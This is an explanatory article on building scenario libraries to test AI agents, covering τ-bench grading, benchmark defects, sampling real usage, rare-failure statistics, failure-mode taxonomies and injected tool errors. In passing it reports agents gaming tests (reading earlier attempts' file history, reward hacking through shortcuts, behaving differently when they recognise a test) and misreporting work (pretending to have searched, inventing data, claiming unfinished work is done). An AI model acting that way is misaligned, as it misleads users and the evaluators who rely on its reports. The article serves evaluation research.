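# Scenario libraries for evaluating AI agents, and the use of deliberately injected errors

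## What a scenario library is and how an agent is tested with one

A scenario library is a maintained collection of prepared tests for AI agents. Each scenario gives an agent a task in a situation the evaluator has set up, such as an airline's booking system with a customer waiting, and the evaluator then examines what the agent did. Companies use these libraries to judge whether an agent is ready for release and whether the newest version has got worse at anything. Researchers use them to compare models and study how agents fail. In some scenarios the evaluator also deliberately introduces an error, so that a tool returns a wrong figure or confirms a booking it never made. Engineers have long done the same to hardware and ordinary software, and call it fault injection.

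### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. To make a tool call, the model outputs the tool's name and the values to use, in the right format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. For example, the model might request a reservation record, read it, request a list of flights, and then write a message to the customer. The run continues until the job is over or it reaches a step limit. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool result.

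An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, since the same model may do better or worse in a different harness. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. Researchers who want to rank models therefore use the same harness for all of them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, runs every model through its 191 tasks in one harness with one set of tools, so that differences in the process come from the models. A company that runs one of those models in its own harness learns less from the ranking and still has to test that combination.

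Older tests of language models mostly consist of single questions, and a grader compares each answer with a key. (A grader is whatever decides how a run went, whether program code, a language model acting as judge, or a person.) In a run, each step builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect later steps. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, describe an agent that answered questions about a single table of Airbnb listings in New York. A user asked whether average prices differ significantly between boroughs. The agent fetched the averages and standard deviations but not the number of listings in each borough. A t-test, the usual check on whether a difference between averages could be due to chance, needs all three. The agent used five, the number of boroughs, for the missing counts, ran the test and reported the result with complete confidence. All the code ran,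 but the result was meaningless. Nobody could have told this from the final message, but the trajectory shows the made-up five.

Unlike a wrong answer to an exam question, an agent's mistake can also change the environment it is working in. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, every later look-up returns the cancelled record.

### One scenario, piece by piece

A scenario consists of a starting state, a task, a set of tools and a grading method, and sometimes includes a simulated user or an injected error. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combined these parts in a form that others still build on. The name stands for tool, agent and user, and the benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds and deploys customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks in a retail domain and 50 in an airline domain. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses the same arrangement of simulated customer, tools and policies.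 Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, extends the original to live voice calls and to a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents.

In one of the airline tasks, a customer with the user name mia_li_2017 wants to change the destination of her most recent reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco, flying on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel the booking and make a new one.

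The database behind this request contains 500 users, 300 flights between 20 American cities, and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access it only through tools. Mia Li's reservation, JK9O19, is a basic economy ticket that she booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May 2024. The scenario is set at 3 p.m. on 15 May.

Those two times matter because of the airline's policy, a document that the agent receives with its instructions. Under the policy, nobody can change a basic economy ticket or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking. So Mia Li can't make the change she asks for, but she has three hours left to cancel. To answer her correctly, the agent has to look up the fare class and the booking time, then apply two rules from a longer list.

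The agent has thirteen tools for this, all short Python functions. Seven don't change the database, such as those that fetch a user's profile or a reservation. The other six do, for example by booking, cancelling or changing flights. Yao and colleagues coded some of the airline's rules into the tools, so the agent gets an error message if it tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text. For example, the number of checked bags a passenger must pay for depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters. Yao and colleagues deliberately left such rules out of the tools, which gives the agent about as much freedom as it would have in a real system.

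A second language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer, Mia Li. It works from a script that the agent never sees, and it can see the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. In the example run that Yao and colleagues print, the agent explains that it cannot change the ticket and offers to cancel and rebook, the customer settles for the cancellation alone, and the agent cancels. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. But the customer's and agent's wording can vary between runs, which is one reason evaluators repeat them.

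When the conversation ends, a program grades it. The program compares the final database with the one that the correct write actions would have produced, and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

A run passes only if both checks pass. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money each of two options would save. The database must show that return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

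This way of grading is fast, and it ignores everything that may legitimately vary, such as tone, the order of questions or a few unnecessary look-ups. But whoever writes the script must ensure that it leads to exactly one correct final database. If the script leaves open which card the customer prefers, two faultless runs can end in different databases, and one of them fails. Yao and colleagues repeatedly revised the scripts after trial runs to remove such gaps, and ran every retail task more than forty times to find suspicious ones.

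Even with a perfect script, the check can pass a bad run or fail a good one. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The run counted as a failure, even though it left the customer better off than the expected solution would have.

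The final-state check also affects which steps of a trajectory matter most to the score. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs on τ-bench with successful reference runs of the same task and counted the differences in the number of writes and of other steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in writes cut the odds of success by 96 percent, and each mismatch in other steps cut them by 19 percent, though writes make up only about one step in six. The grading method explains part of this result, since an extra write usually changes the final database and an extra look-up cannot. Still, when time is short, it makes sense to read the writes in a failed trajectory first.

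### What makes a collection a library

Fifty such tasks in a folder are a start, but they need some record-keeping to be useful for years and to people who did not write them.

Each scenario needs a stated purpose. The Mia Li scenario tests whether an agent refuses a forbidden request and finds the permitted alternative. Without a stated purpose, a maintainer cannot tell what a failure means or whether the next scenario repeats this one. Anthropic separates capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which an agent should nearly always pass and which catch declines in performance. Once agents have learned to solve a capability scenario, it becomes a regression test.

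A library also needs versions, because scores from different versions do not compare. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation of τ²-bench in a UK government code repository, numbers its releases, dates the changes and lists where it departs from the original. One entry is a small lesson in how software fails. In the original code for the banking tasks, a table is missing from the database definition, so a report that the agent submits about an interest discrepancy simply vanishes, with no error. The maintainers added the table. (Scores were safe either way, since the same code builds the expected database and the actual one.)

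A scenario can change even when its files and version number stay the same. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, came out in May 2026 to repair 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had depended on outside software or web resources that changed after the benchmark was built. Eight had allowed too little memory, time or other resources for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task asked for a query in one database language, but its tests required another.

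The third record to keep is a clean reference run. For each task, Anthropic recommends keeping a known working solution that passes all the graders, which proves that the task can be solved and that the graders accept a solution. If the evaluator plans to inject errors, the agent under test also needs its own clean run. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added errors to τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and gave a model the faulted version of a task only after it had solved the clean one. If an agent cannot change a reservation when all the tools work, the evaluator cannot attribute its failure with a broken tool to the fault. He and colleagues also fixed the exact version of τ-bench they used and reset the database before every run. Resetting matters because earlier runs can leave behind information that helps the agent. Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some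 internal tests by reading the file history from previous attempts.

The last item is a record of known defects, and the airline tasks give the strongest reason to keep one. Under the policy, a customer with a delayed flight can receive a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation. In one task the customer wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing. Cuadron and colleagues found that the answer key included a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy and issuing it.

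Other tasks were faulty too. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's public leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set as having known problems in grading or specification. The best accuracy there is 58.8 percent on the full set and 83.1 percent on the 26 tasks left after Princeton HAL removed the doubtful ones. Someone who knew only the lower figure would have badly underrated what agents can do in airline customer service. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains, many of them after outside audits. Anthropic's rule of thumb for finding the remaining faulty tasks is that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the fault is more often in the task than in the model.

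### The planted error and the agent's failure

An injected error, which papers often call a fault, is one the evaluator introduces deliberately. He and colleagues define it as an intervention that makes a tool convey a false statement about some fact while the underlying database supports a different one. The agent fails if it adopts the error, meaning that it acts on the false statement or repeats it as if it were true. In one of their airline cases, the tool reports a successful change to a reservation but changes nothing. An agent adopts the error if it tells the customer the flight has changed. It avoids this failure if it first rereads the reservation and sees that the old flight is still there.

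This error is also silent, meaning that it comes with plausible data and no error message. The vanishing bank report was silent too, but it was a natural error because nobody planted it. The invented sample size in the Airbnb case was also a natural error, made by the agent itself while every tool was working. Evaluators call a recognisable pattern of such errors a failure mode. Jackson and Khan saw three failure modes on their one simple table: losing track of earlier steps as the run grew longer, making up answers that the data could not support, and misusing a tool while carrying on as though nothing were wrong.

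### Four ways to fill a library

Evaluators build a scenario library in four main ways. They can sample real work, turning support tickets, bug reports and logged requests into scenarios. They can list failure modes and write scenarios for each one. They can inject errors into scenarios that already work. Or they can have another language model write the scenarios, usually with a program or a person checking the result.

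Most working libraries mix the four. Yao et al. wrote the τ-bench tasks by hand but had GPT-4 write the code that filled the database. For τ²-bench, Sierra built a generator that assembles tasks from small verifiable actions, such as switching a phone's mobile data on or off. He et al. then used the original tasks as the base for injecting errors.

The approaches differ on what a library should represent. Sampled work reflects what customers ask for most, and may contain hardly any of the rare failures that would do the most damage. A list of failure modes has the opposite bias. Injected errors may be poor stand-ins for the errors that real systems produce, since evaluators tend to plant ones that are easy to code and check. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that the situation is a test. Comparing databases shows whether Mia Li's reservation was cancelled, but a person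 or another model has to read the trajectory and judge correctly whether the agent asked her first.

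## Choosing scenarios from real work

The best argument for sampling real work is that it lets a company estimate how often its agent will fail in use. If the evaluator draws last month's customer requests at random and reproduces them faithfully, the agent's failure rate on them is an estimate of its failure rate next month. Invented tasks may be harder or easier than real ones, and an engineer can only find out which by comparing the two.

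### Why the mix matters

The failure rate in use depends on how common each kind of situation is and how badly the agent copes with it:

failure rate in use = sum over situations of (how often it occurs × how often the agent fails in it)

Suppose an agent fails on 2 percent of routine tasks and on 40 percent of tasks in which a tool breaks, and that a tool breaks in 1 percent of the work. Then the rate in use is

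0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0238

or about 2.4 percent. In a library where half the scenarios have a broken tool, the same agent fails 21 percent of the time. Someone who took that figure for a forecast would be wrong by a factor of nine.

The mix can also reverse a ranking. Say a second agent fails on 3 percent of routine tasks but on only 20 percent of those with a broken tool. It fails 11.5 percent of the half-and-half library and looks almost twice as good as the first agent. In use it fails 3.2 percent of the time, which is worse. (The formula counts all failures alike. If a failure during a breakage does ten times as much damage, the second agent is the better choice after all, so an evaluator who knows the costs should multiply them in.)

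Survey statisticians have long used this sum. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of how to pick tests for language models that work on code, gives it in terms of counts:

θ̂ = Σ (N_p / N) × (s_p / n_p)

Here N_p is the number of real cases in group p, N is the total across all groups, n_p is the number of cases the evaluator tested from group p, and s_p is how many of those failed.

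### Ten million requests and a hundred tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to build agent scenarios from everyday requests. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes personal AI, released it with several partners in November 2026. The researchers started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the embeddings into clusters. A language model read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, classified 233 of the clusters as coherent, and wrote a short description of a typical situation for each.

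Developers turned these descriptions into 100 tasks. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a workspace of about 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. Four people besides the developer reviewed each task. For 90 of the tasks, a language model grades the result against a list of correctness and safety criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, covering every pairing but one, with 53,100 runs in all. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 percent of its attempts. It passed 75.1 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8 percent all three times. The all-three figure will matter more to a user who delegates the same chore every week. The choice of harness made little difference on average, though GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average in one of them.

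Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9 percent) failed a safety criterion. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, and the agent fails if it reveals the entry in its reply. But other safety failures can come from leaving something out. Among the 20 tasks meant for public release, the safety criterion failed most often requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. Of 531 answers, 422 failed it, and an answer that never mentions the pickup counts as a failure. Koc and colleagues found that for six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group, leaving out the relevant point is enough to fail, so the count of safety failures partly measures incomplete answers.

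Real requests supplied the subjects of these tasks, but their difficulty depends on the developers and the review process, so the best agent's score of 62.5 percent should not be read as its success rate on everyday requests. Koc (2026) explains in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record or a similar-looking account. An automated review, which drew on trial runs by two models, also accepted or rejected tasks partly on their difficulty. Each task counts equally in the score, however common the request behind it, and requests outside the 250 largest clusters could not become tasks. The grading is also strict. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right one, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files they had relied on.

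Koc said the team wanted "a good distribution of tasks" that gave "good signals" about the models (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). These aims conflict because a task that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help rank them. Benchmark builders are tempted to drop such tasks, which shifts the distribution. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) measured how this affects estimates of running costs. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug repairs in real software projects, keeping only the tasks that agents passed 30 to 70 percent of the time led to a median cost estimate 20 percent too low, while random sampling came within 2 percent. The filter removed the hardest tasks, which cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty.

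### Starting from reported failures

Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and says many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, changes to an agent often have effects large enough for even a small set to detect. A team with a product in use can find tasks in its bug tracker and support queue, and should start with those that affect users most.

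The set should also include cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it used both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A developer who tests only the first kind could end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

This is good advice for finding out what to fix, but the resulting scenarios don't represent typical use. The agent had already failed at every task taken from a complaint, so its first score will be low however well it serves most customers. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Complaints also leave out silent errors, such as wrong answers that customers believe.

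### Replaying production conversations

OpenAI has come closest to testing whether samples of real use predict failures after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked a random user message from a conversation with an older model, kept everything up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they graded the new model's real conversations the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

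They also compared the forecasts with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on the challenging prompts. In real use it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and replaying conversations had correctly predicted a fall. Among 13 such comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts in seven.

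Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The replay was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average, mainly because many rates had hardly changed. The replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, they estimate, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator therefore has to reproduce the conditions of the real product as well as take a random sample of requests.

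For agents that is much harder, since one run can include hundreds of tool calls. The evaluator can't run an unreleased model on live systems, and often can't rebuild the systems as they were. Williams and colleagues experimented with about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools. To make the simulation realistic, they gave this model the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent when it had all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

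Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the forecast unreliable. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into real use and evaluations, it labelled as evaluations 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9 percent of the conventional tests.

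### Rare events

The main objection to random sampling is that it mostly misses rare events, and some of the worst failures are rare. An event that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tasks appears at least once in a sample of 100 with probability

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

So about nine times out of ten, the evaluator sees nothing. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs enough failure-free runs, n, that such a streak would be unlikely if the rate really were that high:

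0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

As a rule of thumb, the number of clean results needed is three divided by the rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to 100,000 samples, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

These calculations assume that every run uses a new scenario sampled from real work, so repeating the same scenarios doesn't help. ShellBench has 53,100 runs but only 100 tasks, and 531 attempts at choosing a restaurant don't show how an agent would handle a situation that none of the tasks contains.

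An audit also has to detect a failure when it appears in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 real replies, and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, they could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 35,000. If they had allowed for only one unknown kind and assumed the audit would catch it after a single occurrence, the limit would have been about 1 in 230,000. Neither limit rules out a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations.

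### Oversampling and incidents

One reply is to oversample rare scenarios on purpose and correct for it afterwards. If an evaluator ran the agent from the first example 100 times in the real proportions, only one run would have a broken tool. The evaluator could instead split the runs evenly, then multiply the failure rate with working tools by 0.99 and the rate with a broken tool by 0.01, and add the results. This makes the estimate of the overall rate a little less precise (its standard error rises from about 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points), but it provides 50 runs that show how the agent handles a broken tool.

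*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used weights to correct for oversampling in a survey of security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people add to their agents. Only 11.5 percent of the skills came with scripts, but the survey made them 40 percent of its sample to have enough to study. It then gave each skill with scripts a weight of 0.115 / 0.40 = 0.29 and each of the others 0.885 / 0.60 = 1.48, with a further correction for which of two websites a skill came from. Weighting lowered the share of vulnerable skills from 38.7 percent to 27.3 percent, close to the 26.1 percent that an automated scan found in the whole collection.

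The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the weights. If tools break in 3 percent of the work rather than 1 percent, the agent in the example fails 3.1 percent of the time rather than 2.4 percent. A company can count time-outs and error messages in its logs, but silent errors produce neither, so their weights are the least certain.

Another option is to make the model more likely to fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to misbehave. But *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that such weighting can only count failures that the altered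 model produces. The estimate misses any rare failure of the original that the altered version seldom shows, and it is very noisy if a few failures carry most of the weight.

Evaluators can also add a scenario whenever something goes wrong in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find previously unknown misbehaviour from how users respond to it, which doesn't depend on anyone filing a complaint. Scenarios can also come from incident reports and from lists of failure modes that haven't yet caused an incident. But one incident is weak evidence of how often the same thing will happen again, so it makes sense to keep these scenarios apart from the random sample and to report their pass or fail results separately from the estimated failure rate.

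### Private logs and old logs

The people with the best data usually can't share it. For privacy reasons, Koc and colleagues can't release the ten million requests behind ShellBench, or even summary statistics about them, so outsiders can't check how well the 100 tasks reflect those requests. Privacy also limits what data a company can use itself. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information from their ChatGPT data and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, both of which an evaluator of office agents would particularly want.

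Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. New models' replies to about 100,000 of these conversations predicted real misbehaviour rates to within a factor of roughly three on average. That is better than one might expect, given that the data is old and 3 percent of the sampled conversations are only a greeting. But on the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work is finished, the errors were about 37 times as large as on the other categories. Outsiders who want to test agents on real work still lack a good public source.

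Private logs also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of that. They had sampled from a long period and later thought that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. Even recent logs only record what people asked the old agent to do. If the new agent can make payments and the old one couldn't, the logs contain no payments that went wrong, and reweighting the logs can't add any.

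## Choosing scenarios to cover a list of failure modes

An evaluator can list ways a payment might go wrong even if the logs contain no payments. The agent could pay twice, pay the wrong account or exceed its limit, and each of these can become a scenario before the agent handles real money. The list can also include rare failures that random samples mostly miss, such as one that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

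AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends listing the failure modes of every agent. It sorts failures into three groups: failures of things the agent depends on, such as a tool that times out; breakdowns in coordination between agents, such as lost or duplicated messages; and disruptions to the business process, such as a late approval or a changed input format. According to AWS, teams most often overlook business disruptions, because every component responds normally even though the outcome is wrong. A team that follows the guidance names an owner for each group, writes tests for the known failures, blocks any release that handles them worse than before, and adds new failures from incidents every quarter.

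### Where the lists come from

One way to make a list of failure modes is to read what agents have done wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for multi-agent systems and called the result MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts read 150 trajectories using open coding, a method from the social sciences in which readers start without categories, describe each problem as they find it, and group the descriptions as patterns appear. They stopped when further reading produced no new failure modes. Annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds, each time independently labelling five new trajectories and comparing their labels. The final list has fourteen modes.

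| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
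| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and 0.79 on systems not used to make the list. A language model that labelled trajectories with the same definitions reached 0.77 against the experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reuses MAST to study when an agent should consult a stronger model, also gives the raw accuracy behind that 0.77, which is 94 percent. The two numbers imply chance agreement of about 74 percent. Chance agreement is that high because most modes are absent from most trajectories, so an annotator who always answered "absent"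 would usually be right. Reporting only raw agreement on such a list therefore makes the labels look better than they are.

The labels also depend on what the annotator sees. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional model judges only the final response and the correct answer, and they disagreed on the finer causes of failure.

The other way to make a list is to reason from what an agent is allowed to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for banks, insurers and similar companies. The company first describes how much the agent does without human approval, the setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data through moving funds to creating other agents.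 This description determines the tests. For example, a payment agent with a spending limit should complete a standard transfer but pause and seek approval for one above its limit.

Hsu and colleagues want a balanced set to include routine and difficult work within the agent's scope, requests near or beyond the edge of it, and attempts to get the agent to do something prohibited. The rest of their classes are kinds of trouble:

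- tool, data or network failures
- unclear or conflicting instructions
- hostile inputs, including instructions hidden in outside material
- outdated or inconsistent data
- slow handoffs to a person
- failed communication or delegation between agents
- situations in which the agent has to stop safely or recover

A coverage record then shows which operating conditions, actions, consequences, evaluation methods and safeguards the tests included, and which they missed. Some results are floors, meaning that one failure blocks the agent's approval regardless of its average performance. This is a sensible design for a bank, where one unauthorised transfer can outweigh a thousand correct ones. The design is still a working draft.

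### From a failure mode to a scenario

A scenario needs both a situation and the bad behaviour it might provoke. "Repeating steps" names only the behaviour, and "outdated data" names only the situation. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents write new training tasks, has a useful test of whether a failure mode is specific enough. A reader who has never seen the original task should be able to build a different task that provokes the same behaviour. "Made a reasoning error" is too vague to pass, and "confused one exemption date" is too narrow because it describes a symptom in one task. In the paper's example of a mode that passes, the agent is faced with two conflicting sources and goes by their timestamps without reading whether one explicitly replaces the other.

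*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned one such failure mode into scenarios across twelve tasks. The steps below use a refund as the example.

1. State the mode. The agent makes a change, receives an unclear reply, and carries on without finding out whether the change happened.
2. Pick a task where this matters, which means one that changes something. A refund qualifies and a question about opening hours doesn't.
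3. Create the trigger. The first time the agent submits the refund, the tool returns an ambiguous status.
4. Rule out lucky guesses by building two versions with the same reply. In one the refund went through, and in the other it didn't. An agent that always assumes success will fail the second version, and an agent that always resubmits may pay twice in the first.
5. Write the pass criterion. A program inspects the final state, which must contain exactly one refund of the right amount.
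6. Run the same task without the trigger, to see whether the agent can do it at all.

Fifteen models attempted each of the twelve tasks once in each form. They completed 70 of 180 clean runs, 67 of 180 when the change had taken effect, and 14 of 180 when it hadn't. If Zhu and colleagues had built only the version in which the change took effect, unclear replies would have looked almost harmless, because ignoring the reply does no harm when the change has already been made. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant record nor successfully repeated the operation.

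Some failure modes are harder to see in the final state. One is reward hacking, where an agent cheats, for instance by satisfying a task's automatic checks without doing the work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a detectable shortcut in each task so that a program can record whether the agent took it. The agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

### Measuring coverage

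The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed failure modes with at least one scenario. A library whose scenarios exercise seven of MAST's fourteen modes has 50 percent coverage. Maintainers should first remove the modes that cannot occur in the system being tested. As *Ask Your Advisor* points out, several of MAST's modes require communication between agents, so a library for a single agent could never cover the full list.

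A scenario written to provoke a failure mode may also fail to do so, because the agent gets stuck earlier or takes another route. Luo and colleagues therefore count a mode as covered only if an attempt reached the decision that the mode describes. A language model judges this and has to cite the attempt, the step and the exact words.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures a benchmark's coverage by whether its tasks need structurally different tool sequences, and uses no list of failures. A tool sequence is the ordered list of tool names in a task's correct solution. For Mia Li's request, that means looking up her profile, looking up her reservation and cancelling it. Benchmark authors usually write the customer's story first and work out the tools afterwards, so ten stories that sound different may need the same three tools in the same order.

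Their method, TASTE, starts from the sequences. A simple statistical model chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it, and a language model judges whether the finished sequence could solve a realistic request. The statistical model learns from both kinds of verdict:

P(next tool | previous two tools) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T

S⁺ is the estimated chance that this tool follows the previous two in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is the same estimate for implausible sequences. The weight λ sets how much S⁻ counts, and T, which changes during training, sets how strongly the model favours high-scoring tools. This teaches the model, for example, not to modify a reservation after cancelling it. In the airline domain, 6.7 percent of sequences were plausible when tools were chosen at random, and 86.7 percent were plausible after training.

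TASTE then samples 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones, and keeps the most central sequence from each group. It measures how different two sequences are by adding up the edits needed to turn one into the other. Swapping a tool for one with a similar function adds 0.33, swapping it for another of the same type (one look-up for another, say) adds 0.66, and any other edit adds 1. Finally, language models write a customer story and database records for each sequence and check that an agent can solve the task with partial hints. They then make the task harder by making the customer vague or uncooperative and adding decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

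Keren and colleagues used TASTE to rebuild the airline, retail and telecom sets of τ²-bench with the same number of tasks, for $725. The distance between tool sequences rose by up to 124 percent, and the type-token ratio, the share of short tool combinations that are distinct, rose by up to 111 percent. (The sequences search–book–pay and search–book–cancel contain four pairs of neighbouring tools, three of them distinct, so their ratio for pairs is 0.75.) Simply prompting a newer model provides some of this variety more cheaply. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE, although TASTE's had a much higher type-token ratio.

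Scores mostly fell on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash went from 0.82 to 0.56 on the airline tasks and from 0.94 to 0.61 on the telecom tasks. Because the tasks also became harder in other ways, these drops don't establish that the old benchmark had missed weaknesses in unusual tool combinations. In tests on two domains, the final hardening step alone cut success rates by 36 to 55 percent. That step keeps each task's tool sequence, so by the paper's own definition it adds no coverage, and a measure based on tool sequences doesn't capture whatever made the agents fail there.

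Whether the models' ranking changed between the original and new airline tasks also depended on which model played the customer. When Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Flash on the original tasks (0.57 to 0.72) but led on the new ones (0.49 to 0.34). When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash led on both.

### Counting combinations

Difficult customers and broken tools are conditions, and an evaluator can count combinations of those as well. Suppose a library varies four things: nine types of injected error, three persistence settings (the error occurs once, for several calls or throughout the run), eight tools and four styles of simulated user. The number of possible scenarios is

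9 × 3 × 8 × 4 = 864

At ten runs each, that is 8,640 runs for every new version of the agent. Software testers often cover every pair of values rather than every combination, so that each error type appears at least once with each tool, each tool at least once with each user style, and so on. This takes at least 72 scenarios, because nine error types and eight tools form 72 pairs and each scenario can contain only one of them.

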